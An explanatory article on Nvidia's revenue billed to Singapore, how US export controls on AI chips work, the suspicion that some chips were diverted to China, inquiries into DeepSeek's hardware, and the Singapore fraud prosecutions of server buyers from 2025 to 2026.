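# Nvidia's Singapore-billed revenue and the suspicion of chip smuggling to China

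## Export controls and Nvidia's Singapore billing figure up to January 2025

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors used to run most large AI systems. In its fiscal year 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, it had revenue of $130.5 billion. Customers invoiced at Singapore addresses accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, more than those in any other country except the United States. Few of the products went to Singapore, which has limited land and electricity for data centres. Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to send Nvidia's most capable chips to China, and American lawmakers and officials came to suspect that some chips billed to Singapore were ending up in China. Nvidia and the Singapore government replied that the figure was based on where customers received invoices, not where they received goods. Ordinary invoicing could account for nearly all of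 the revenue even if some chips reached China.

### The US chip controls

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, perform many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of AI. Developers link thousands of them together to train a large model, so the chips are a convenient target for export controls. They are also easier to control than software or research papers because they are physical goods, a handful of companies design them, and nearly all are produced with some American tools and equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued its main rules on 7 October 2022. It argued that China could use advanced computing to develop weapons, plan military operations and monitor its own population.

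Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, states that in August 2022 the government announced a licence requirement for exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Russia. The requirement covered two AI chips, the A100 and the H100, and any system containing them. The October 2022 rules set general limits based on a chip's computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that stayed under the limit.

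BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It replaced the link-speed test with limits on total processing performance (roughly, operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and on performance density, which is that total divided by the chip's area. The A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, now needed a licence. BIS also extended the requirement to many countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Singapore. On 23 October the US government told Nvidia to apply the new requirements immediately to five of its products. As of February 2025 Nvidia had received no licence to ship the restricted products to China, and it understood that its partners and customers had received none either. It could still sell China weaker chips such as the H20, which needed no licence until April 2025.

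The 2023 rules also require exporters to get a licence before supplying chips above the limits to any company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China. This includes the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if the servers will never leave Singapore. Before October 2023, the main test was the chips' destination, and such a subsidiary could generally buy H100s for use outside China. Some early commentary missed the change. *Singapore joins China and the US as a key AI player*, a feature by the business news site KrASIA, describes Chinese companies in Singapore as still free to buy from Nvidia through regular channels, but by then this was true only of chips below the limits.

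On 15 January 2025 the US government published another rule, "AI Diffusion", that would have required a licence for controlled chips almost everywhere in the world after 120 days. The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

### Invoice, shipment, headquarters and use

A single sale of AI hardware can involve four places: the billing location, where the customer's invoice is sent; the shipping location, where the seller delivers the goods; the headquarters location, where the customer has its head office; and the place of final use, where the end user, the organisation that needs the machines, runs them. Until the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing location. Export licensing depends largely on the other three places and hardly at all on the invoice address alone.

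The four places can differ because Nvidia's chips usually pass through several companies before reaching their users. Nvidia has no chip factories. TSMC and Samsung make the silicon wafers, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the products. Nvidia then sells mostly to what it calls direct customers: server makers, makers of add-in boards, distributors, and system integrators, which build complete installations from parts. These sell to indirect customers, such as cloud providers, internet companies, other businesses and public bodies. Some large users order from Nvidia themselves and have an integrator finish the machines. Nvidia knows what its direct customers order, but it can only estimate what an indirect customer has bought, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

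For example, a hypothetical cloud company based in Seattle could order $100 million of processors from Nvidia through its own Singapore office and have the finished servers sent to its data centre in Ohio. Nvidia would record the sale as Singapore-billed revenue, even though the chips never entered Singapore and nobody needed an export licence.

Suppose a reseller in Singapore buys $100 million of Dell servers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia sold those chips to Dell, and if it sent the invoice to Dell's purchasing office in Texas, it recorded the revenue under the United States. The reseller is Dell's customer, so its order adds nothing to the Singapore revenue in Nvidia's accounts. If the reseller told Dell the servers would stay in Singapore and then sent them to Shanghai, that would be diversion, the sending of goods to a destination or user other than the one declared, but Nvidia's Singapore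 revenue would still not change. The fraud charges that Singapore prosecutors brought in February 2025 also concern purchases from server suppliers.

| | Seattle cloud company | Singapore reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's direct customer | The cloud company's Singapore office | Dell |
| Billing location in Nvidia's accounts | Singapore | United States |
| First destination of the servers | United States | Singapore |
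| Headquarters of the server buyer | United States | Singapore |
| Final use | United States | Singapore as declared, China in fact |

The size of the Singapore figure therefore does not show whether chips were diverted, or how many. Sorting revenue by customer headquarters, as Nvidia has done since late 2025, has a similar weakness. Nvidia estimated in *Segment Information* (2026) that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

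### The revenue series

Nvidia's Singapore-billed revenue rose from $2,288 million in fiscal 2023 (about 8% of its total revenue) to $6,831 million (11%) in fiscal 2024 and $23,684 million (18%) in fiscal 2025. Nvidia did not publish the annual series in this form until February 2025. Its annual report a year earlier (Nvidia, 2024) counted Singapore under "Other countries", where it made up two-thirds of the $10,245 million reported for fiscal 2024.

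The quarterly figures changed less smoothly. Nvidia published four of the figures below in its quarterly reports, and the rest were calculated by subtraction from its cumulative totals.

| Quarter ended | Singapore-billed revenue ($ million) | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | 762 | 11% |
| 30 July 2023 | 1,042 | 8% |
| 29 October 2023 | 2,702 | 15% |
| 28 January 2024 | 2,325 | 11% |
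| 28 April 2024 | 4,037 | 16% |
| 28 July 2024 | 5,622 | 19% |
| 27 October 2024 | 7,697 | 22% |
| 26 January 2025 | 6,328 | 16% |

Nvidia's Singapore revenue first drew public notice in November 2023, when *Segment Information* (2023), a note to the company's quarterly accounts, listed it separately. According to KrASIA, this was the first time Nvidia had done so. Singapore accounted for 15% of the quarter's revenue, and the amount was five times the $536 million of a year earlier. Most commentators attributed this to local demand. In a CNBC story that NBC Washington also ran as *One tiny country drove 15% of Nvidia's revenue*, an analyst at Maybank Securities credited Singapore's many data centres, and analysts at Citi pointed to specialised cloud providers setting up in the region.

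The trade publication Data Center Dynamics wrote that Nvidia was "shipping" the goods to Singapore, and calculated spending of $600 per inhabitant, compared with $60 in the United States. It also gave good reasons to doubt that Singapore could house them. The country's existing data centres were mostly full and would have needed new power and cooling for large fleets of Nvidia processors. After a three-year freeze on construction, the authorities had allocated only 80 megawatts of new capacity. As a rough estimate, the $2.7 billion spent in one quarter would buy 90,000 H100 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so together they would need nearly 120 megawatts before cooling, more than the entire new allocation.

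People offered several guesses about where the chips went if they did not stay in Singapore. A representative of an unnamed Chinese company told KrASIA that chips bought in Singapore probably went to data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia, where construction was booming, notably just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. A commenter quoted by Data Center Dynamics noted that Singapore was only the billing location. Another, a student, suggested that Chinese companies were setting up shell companies there to get round the US sanctions. This suggestion, for which the student offered no evidence, appeared in print within days of the filing.

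Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue peaked in the quarter from August to October 2024. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2024) for that quarter lists $7,697 million for Singapore, or 22% of revenue, compared with $5,416 million for China and $5,153 million for Taiwan.

### Why companies have their invoices sent to Singapore

Multinational companies often route purchases for many national branches through one subsidiary, commonly in Singapore. GuruFocus' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Revenue from Singapore Remains Minimal* (2025), an investor site's report of remarks by a Singapore official, describes centralised billing as common practice among global companies. A single purchasing office can negotiate on the whole group's volume and deal with the supplier under one contract. Centralised billing also simplifies currency management. Nvidia sells almost entirely in US dollars, and a group that pays from one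 treasury centre can manage its dollars there instead of in a dozen subsidiaries. Singapore has no exchange controls to restrict this.

Tax also favours billing in Singapore. The corporate rate is 17%, against a federal rate of 21% in the United States, and the government offers lower rates to approved trading companies and treasury centres. Singapore's goods and services tax does not apply to goods that a company buys and delivers entirely outside the country, so billing there need not add to the cost of a server delivered in the United States.

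Nvidia has said little about why its customers are invoiced through Singapore. In its February 2025 annual report, it wrote that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing". The same month, amid questions about the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) relayed Nvidia's fuller explanation that many US and European companies with operations in Singapore use their entities there to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other Western countries. Neither explanation mentions tax or treasury reasons or identifies a customer.

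In its note of November 2023, Nvidia stated only that it reported revenue by the customer's billing location. In *Segment Information* (2024), for the quarter to July 2024, it added that most shipments associated with Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". It repeated the sentence for the quarter to October, and in February 2025 it put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of the year's revenue.

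### Grounds for suspicion

Singapore-billed revenue rose tenfold in two years, while Nvidia's total revenue rose not quite fivefold and the amounts billed to Taiwan and to China each roughly tripled. Much of the difference probably reflects the kind of customer involved. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 7.7 times and its US-billed revenue 7.4 times, so a billing hub for large data-centre buyers would have grown nearly as fast as Singapore did. If Singapore-billed revenue had grown at the same rate as data-centre revenue, it would have reached about $17.6 billion in fiscal 2025. The other $6 billion could be explained by more multinationals moving their purchasing to Singapore, new cloud companies in the region, or resale to China.

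On the day Nvidia reported the 15% quarter, King (2023), in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*, reported the company's warning that its sales to places under the new controls would decline significantly. In the next quarter, China-billed revenue fell from $4,030 million to $1,946 million, and Singapore-billed revenue fell as well. Singapore-billed revenue then climbed steeply during 2024, when China-billed revenue was also recovering. Because the two moved in the same direction both times, this does not look like simple substitution of one billing address for another. Resellers further down the chain could still have diverted chips, and their purchases may never have appeared under Singapore at all.

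Nvidia's 2024 footnote ruled out the possibility that the chips were staying in Singapore, but Nvidia did not quantify "insignificant" or name the countries that had received them. Even a full list of shipping locations would not have shown where all the chips ended up, because Nvidia often delivers to server plants, and the finished servers are shipped onward under another company's paperwork.

Nvidia also did not name the buyers. For the quarter to October 2024, it disclosed that three direct customers, labelled A, B and C, each accounted for 12% of revenue, and cautioned that a letter might refer to a different company in another report. For the full year, it estimated that one indirect customer, which bought partly through Direct Customer B, accounted for 10% or more of revenue. Withholding customer names is normal in the industry, and Nvidia did not link any of the letters to Singapore.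 Outsiders therefore had no customer list to show whether the $7.7 billion billed there in a single quarter came from American cloud companies or little-known resellers.

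## Questions from Washington and the answers from Singapore and Nvidia in 2025

### The first inquiries and DeepSeek

The US government was already asking Nvidia about smuggling before Singapore's share of the company's revenue became a political issue. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its products had reached China over the previous year. Nvidia then asked Dell and Super Micro, two large makers of servers containing its chips, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to ThePrint's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*, a copy of Reuters' summary. Fortune (2025) reported that the checks were meant to verify that customers still had the servers they had bought. Because inspectors look for the machines themselves, such checks can detect diversion that would never show in Nvidia's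 revenue table.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, released R1, which matched the leading American models in some respects. DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million on training, and technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Officials in Washington wanted to know which chips DeepSeek had used. Its researchers had written that they trained an earlier model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. But DeepSeek had not fully identified its hardware, according to *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Edge Singapore.

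### The letter to Mike Waltz

On 29 January John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Mike Waltz, the national security adviser (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). President Trump had ordered a review of export controls nine days earlier. In the letter, they asked Waltz to consider restricting the H20 and barring most federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models. They also wanted stronger controls on shipments through third countries with a high risk of diversion, and gave Singapore as an example.

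As evidence, they cited the 22% of Nvidia's revenue billed in Singapore in the quarter to October 2024. They noted that, according to Nvidia, most of the shipments "ultimately went to users outside of Singapore". They concluded that countries like Singapore should face "strict licensing requirements" unless they were willing to crack down on Chinese transshipment through their territory.

Nvidia's footnote made a narrower claim, that most shipments went to locations other than Singapore, and did not mention users. The footnote also suggests a gap in the proposed licence requirement for shipments to Singapore. The requirement would not cover chips that a Singapore company bought, had delivered to Malaysia and then sent on to China, because they would never pass through Singapore. It would cover servers that Dell or Super Micro delivered to a Singapore reseller, but those sales may not be counted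 in Nvidia's 22%.

The AI Diffusion rule, published two weeks earlier and abandoned in May, contained a similar requirement. It would have required a licence for large shipments to Singapore, but only a notification for those of fewer than about 1,700 processors.

The Diplomat (2025) drew the same inference from the revenue figure, writing that Singapore "suspiciously" accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, up from 9% two years before.

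### Lutnick's remarks and the reported inquiry

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, appeared before a Senate committee on the day of the letter. He said DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and found ways around the controls, and he promised to be "very strong" on the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "I do not believe that DeepSeek was done all above board." In the remarks these outlets quoted, Lutnick did not mention Singapore or explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

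A day later, Bloomberg Law's *US Probing If DeepSeek Got Nvidia Chips From Firms in Singapore* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that US officials were examining whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. The fuller version in The Edge Singapore identified them as White House and FBI officials. The FBI declined to comment. According to Fox Business' *US reportedly investigating whether China's DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*, Reuters separately reported a Commerce Department inquiry into DeepSeek's chips, and a Reuters source said that organised smuggling had been traced to Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

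Nvidia replied that its Singapore revenue did not indicate diversion to China. Its filings, a spokesperson said, gave "'bill to' not 'ship to' locations".

No published result of the inquiry is known. In April the House committee still described the Commerce investigation as under way. In June an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain H100s and other high-end chips, an account relayed in Awesome Capital's *DeepSeek gets Nvidia's high-end GPUs via Singapore* (2025). Three other unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek could still get H100s after the ban, but had far fewer than 50,000 high-end chips, according to Asia Times. These anonymous allegations make purchases through intermediaries more plausible, but do not connect any particular purchase with the revenue Nvidia billed to Singapore.

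### Singapore's replies

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry answered on 1 February. It repeated Nvidia's account that Western companies were buying through their Singapore offices. On whether chips had reached DeepSeek, it cited only Nvidia's statement that there was "no reason to believe" DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore. The ministry said it expected American companies such as Nvidia to comply with US export controls and Singapore law, and that Singapore's customs and police would continue to work with their US counterparts.

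Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1% of the company's overall revenue in the quarter from August to October 2024 (Gao and Heijmans, 2025, *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says*). He said these products went mostly to major enterprises and the government. He also said the government had found "so far from our checks" that billing was separate from shipping, which suggests that officials had by then looked at more than Nvidia's filings.

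Nvidia's revenue for that quarter was $35,082 million, so Tan's figure means deliveries were worth less than $351 million, compared with $7,697 million billed to Singapore. At an assumed $30,000 each, $351 million would pay for about 11,700 H100s, slightly more than the 10,000 that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had access to. Tan's description of the users suggests ordinary domestic demand, but the percentage alone would not rule out a smuggling operation large enough to matter to one Chinese developer.

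### Under 2% of which total?

Eight days after Tan spoke, Nvidia stated in its annual report that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its total revenue for fiscal 2025. Total revenue was $130.5 billion, so 2% would be about $2.6 billion.

Some press reports instead took 2% of the $23,684 million billed to Singapore and reported the ceiling as $473 million, less than a fifth of the correct figure. The correct figure is about 11% of the Singapore line and close to the $2.7 billion in quarterly billings that first drew attention to Singapore in 2023. However, Nvidia gave only an upper limit, and actual deliveries may have been much smaller. Tan's 1% is compatible with that limit because it covered a single quarter.

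The percentage also covers only Nvidia's own deliveries, so it would not include servers that Dell or another maker sent to a Singapore reseller. At least $21 billion of the goods billed to Singapore went elsewhere, and Nvidia's annual report did not list the destinations.

### The committee's April report and its request for records

The House Select Committee on the CCP took up the revenue figure again on 16 April 2025, in a report on DeepSeek. It charted the shares of Nvidia's revenue from China and Singapore. In January 2022 China accounted for 25% and Singapore for less than 5%, but the positions reversed after the export controls. The committee wrote that Nvidia's filings showed Singapore as "the destination" for a significant portion of sales, while actual shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue. In its view, this raised the question of whether Chinese customers were diverting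 chips sold through Singapore.

The filings listed billing locations, so the contrast is weaker than the committee made it appear. A large gap between invoices and deliveries could arise because multinationals were buying centrally through Singapore, or because Singapore front companies were buying for China and taking delivery elsewhere. The chart is also weak because it shows percentages. In dollars, Nvidia's China-billed revenue roughly tripled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, and China's share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster.

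On DeepSeek's own hardware, the committee relied on SemiAnalysis, which put the company's holdings at 60,000 Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Only before the August 2022 licence requirement |

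DeepSeek or its affiliates could therefore have bought 50,000 of the chips lawfully, if they did so in time. The committee noted that High-Flyer, the hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, had a computing cluster with 10,000 A100s. The H100s are harder to explain, although "access" could include chips that DeepSeek rented in a data centre abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), blurred this difference by suggesting that all 60,000 might have been obtained by circumventing the controls. The report also described the February arrests in Singapore as a case of exports to DeepSeek. According to Fortune, Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, had not made that link when he discussed the case in March.

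The committee recommended more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and location-verification technology on chips exported under licence to high-risk countries. It suggested that the government consider making chipmakers track end users and report them to BIS. For Singapore, it proposed closer scrutiny of exports, joint law enforcement and more prosecutions, without repeating January's call for strict licensing.

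Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia that day, setting a deadline of 30 April. They asked about customers from 11 Asian countries, singling out Malaysia and Singapore, that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and about the organisations ultimately using the chips (Bloomberg, carried by Claims Journal, 2025). They also asked for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and any contracts with Chinese entities under US restrictions, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025).

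Customer names, quantities and end users would be far more useful for detecting diversion than a revenue total, but the request had gaps. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so a buyer could acquire 62 servers, with chips alone worth perhaps $15 million, and stay below the threshold. Nvidia may also have no record of a reseller two or three steps down the supply chain.

Nvidia answered that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that products associated with Singapore went to other locations, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". In a longer version of the statement, quoted by Tom's Hardware and reposted by Ahanova, it added that the billing addresses often belonged to subsidiaries of American customers. Contractors in Taiwan build servers for customers all over the world, so many chips sent there are later shipped elsewhere, and Nvidia's answer does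 not establish where those chips ended up.

In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senators disputed this in a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, citing a criminal case in which defendants allegedly sold servers with H200 and B200 chips to users in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) did obtain some records from Nvidia, but used them in a January 2026 letter on a separate matter from who was buying through Singapore. The letter, to Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, described the technical support Nvidia had given DeepSeek, which Nvidia had treated as a legitimate commercial partner.

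### The 99% statement

Nvidia gave its most specific answer about the buyers in two quarterly reports. The report published in May 2025 listed $9,017 million of Singapore-billed revenue for the quarter to 27 April, or 20% of the total. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), published in August, listed $10,156 million, or 22%, for the quarter to 27 July. Nvidia stated that US-based customers had ordered more than 99% of the controlled chips billed to Singapore in these quarters, measured by revenue. Controlled chips are those that fall under US export classifications 3A090.a or 4A090.a, such as the H100 and B200.

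The two quarters total $19.2 billion. Even if all of it had been for controlled chips, customers based outside the United States would have ordered less than $192 million of them. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, in which little-known Singapore companies bought billions of dollars of controlled chips directly from Nvidia. The claim is Nvidia's own, but it appears in a regulatory filing, where a false statement would expose the company to legal action.

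It covers only February to July 2025, though. Singapore-billed revenue grew fastest in 2024, and any chips that DeepSeek used to develop R1 must have been in place before February 2025.

The statement also leaves out the H20, which falls below the limits in those classifications. The US government imposed a separate licence requirement on it in April 2025. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to an unrestricted customer outside China in the quarter to July. Its H20 sales were about $4 billion higher in the previous quarter. The 99% excludes any of these sales billed to Singapore, as well as networking equipment and gaming cards below the limits.

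A more serious problem is that "US-based" describes the company placing the order. Suppose the Singapore office of a Texas server maker orders 1,000 B200s from Nvidia, builds them into servers and sells the servers to a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, which sends them to Shanghai. All 1,000 chips would count towards the 99%. Nvidia noted in the August report that it assigned revenue by the billing location of direct customers, even when it estimated that the revenue was attributable to indirect customers elsewhere. The people Singapore charged in February 2025 had allegedly deceived server suppliers, and Nvidia's figure could include purchases of that kind.

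### The switch to headquarters location

In November 2025, in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to 26 October, Nvidia began sorting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing location, and Singapore no longer had its own line. The old series ends in July 2025, but Nvidia also restated earlier periods, so the two methods can be compared for fiscal 2025.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue ($ million) | By billing location | By headquarters location | Change |
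|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61,257 | 77,482 | +16,225 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17,108 | 25,048 | +7,940 |
| Taiwan | 20,573 | 23,600 | +3,027 |
| Singapore and Other | 31,559 | 4,367 | −27,192 |
| Total | 130,497 | 130,497 | 0 |

Nvidia has not published a breakdown of the old Singapore line by customer headquarters, but a minimum can be calculated from its filings. Under the new method, customers based outside the United States, China and Taiwan, including all those in Singapore, Europe and Japan, account for $4,367 million. Even if Nvidia had invoiced all of them in Singapore, at least $19.3 billion, or 82%, of the $23,684 million Singapore line must have come from companies based in the United States, Taiwan or China.

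This supports Nvidia's basic account that foreign groups receive their invoices in Singapore. It also shows that European companies, which Singapore's trade ministry had mentioned alongside American ones in February, were at most a minor part of the explanation.

The $7,940 million increase for China may include revenue from the old "Other" line, which held $7,875 million and which Nvidia redistributed along with the Singapore line. Assuming for simplicity that every company invoiced in the United States, China or Taiwan also had its headquarters there, the Chinese part of the Singapore line could be anything from $65 million, if the whole "Other" line belonged to Chinese companies, to $7.9 billion, if none of it did. By the same reasoning, the American part could be anything from $8.4 billion to $16.2 billion.

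Even these ranges depend on an assumption that is probably wrong in places. If a Taiwanese server maker receives invoices at a subsidiary in California, for example, its purchases would have moved from the United States to Taiwan in the restated table. The published figures are not detailed enough to recover the split.

Under the simplified assumption, American companies accounted for at most 69% of Nvidia's Singapore-billed revenue in fiscal 2025. This does not contradict the 99% figure in Nvidia's later statement, which covered a different period and only controlled chips.

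Revenue from Chinese companies does not imply a breach of the controls either. A company based in China needed a licence for controlled chips wherever it wanted to use them, but the restated table does not separate controlled chips from other products. In 2024 a Chinese internet company could lawfully have ordered H20s through its Singapore subsidiary and shipped them straight to Beijing without a licence, and the sale would have counted towards the $7.9 billion.

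## The Singapore fraud prosecutions, 2025–2026

While American lawmakers were asking about Nvidia's revenue table, police in Singapore were investigating specific server purchases. By November 2026, prosecutors there had charged five people and six companies. They mainly allege that buyers lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers, and none of the charges is for breaking US export controls.

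### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country has adopted on its own. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal obligation to do so, but would enforce controls agreed multilaterally (Chua, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, 2025). K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, repeated this position in a parliamentary reply in April 2026 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). The US limits on AI chips are unilateral, so a Singapore company does not commit an offence in Singapore merely by breaching them.

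Lying to obtain the servers can be fraud by false representation, which section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code punishes with up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. Server makers have reason to ask who the end user will be, because US export rules apply to the chips they sell. For example, a company might tell Dell that it will run 100 servers itself when it has already agreed to sell them to someone else. If it made the statement dishonestly, prosecutors can bring a case regardless of whether the servers held controlled chips or where they ended up. A conviction would therefore not in itself prove that any chips reached China.

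### From the tip-off to the $390 million estimate

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. Police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people on 26 February 2025, eight days after Tan See Leng told parliament how little Nvidia hardware was delivered to Singapore. Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February.

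Two of the three defendants, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, are Singaporeans who worked for Aperia, a local technology group. Wei was its chief executive. Police later described Woon as head of sales, though early press reports called him chief operating officer. The third defendant, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

At a briefing on 3 March, Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not know whether they had stayed there. He said the tip-off had not come from any government and the United States had made no request in the matter. He called the case "unrelated" to speculation about the circumvention of US controls, but also said the servers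 might contain items subject to those controls. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that Singapore was investigating breaches of its own law and was not acting for the United States.

At the briefing Shanmugam also said that declarations to Singapore's agencies about the servers' final destination might have been inaccurate, in which case those agencies would have been defrauded. The fraud charges instead concern statements to suppliers, mostly about the end user. Customs officers opened a separate inquiry under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, but none of the charges that police listed in July 2026 were under either law.

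On 6 March prosecutors brought a second charge against both Wei and Woon, alleging that the two men conspired in 2024 to defraud Dell and Super Micro by promising not to transfer the servers to anyone except the authorised recipients. Li already faced a charge of telling Super Micro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. His new charge, under the Computer Misuse Act, concerned unauthorised use of a bank account to make and receive transfers for the company. By then investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, Chua reported.

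*Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025) reported that a week later prosecutors believed the transactions involving Wei and Woon came to about $250 million and those involving Li to $140 million, which together make the $390 million given in headlines. Prosecutors also said that Wei was believed to have received an eight-figure dividend, and Woon a seven-figure bonus, from a company involved in the case. The court offered bail of S$1 million to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon. Wei's lawyer asked for proof of the value of the transactions, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail, *Singapore prosecutors say US servers fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

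In June 2025 prosecutors asked for another eight weeks. They said the police investigation was not far enough along for a pre-trial conference, the hearing at which a court prepares a case for trial. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Li's lawyer objected to the delay, while the lawyers for Wei and Woon did not.

### The charges of April and July 2026

On 2 April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) dates the alleged conspiracy from November 2023 to February 2025, the month of the raids.

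In July prosecutors added Asus, a Taiwanese computer maker, to the list of suppliers allegedly deceived. They also charged four companies, the first to be charged in the investigation. One is Luxuriate Your Life, and the other three, Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and A-Speed Infotech, belong to what police call the Aperia Group. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and Lim falsely told the three suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of these three Aperia companies would be the end user.

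| Defendant | Role | Charges as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 others |
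| Aperia International | Company | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Company | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Company | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Company | 2 of fraud |

The allegation against Li has changed since 2025. Prosecutors now say he twice told Super Micro, in November 2023, that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company planned to rent out the servers. Renting out servers is an ordinary cloud business, in which the company keeps the machines while its customers use them. Li's other three charges are for taking part in fraudulent trading, helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and abetting a director's failure to exercise reasonable diligence.

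In the largest money-laundering charge, prosecutors allege that between July and October 2024 Wei put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a Good Class Bungalow (Singapore's planning category for its most exclusive detached houses). Police valued the property at about S$55 million and barred its sale. They also seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. Wei allegedly received a further S$3.2 million of criminal proceeds in his personal accounts, and Woon and Lim about S$1 million each.

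These alleged proceeds add up to about S$43 million, or 13% of the $250 million (S$334 million) in transactions that prosecutors attributed to Wei and Woon in March 2025. The comparison is rough because the July 2026 charges cover an additional supplier and may involve more servers.

### Shi Bingzhe and the 917 servers

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and for the first time identified buyers further down the chain. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge per transaction. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) also counts both companies among the six that prosecutors have taken to court.

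Prosecutors allege that Shi consented to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). They do not accuse him of lying to the server makers. Police treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud and say that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe they were. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

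Reports differ on the date. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) gives 12 November, while AsiaOne gives Friday 13 November and cites police comments made that day. The later date is more likely because the home affairs ministry published a long statement on the investigations on 12 November that did not mention Shi.

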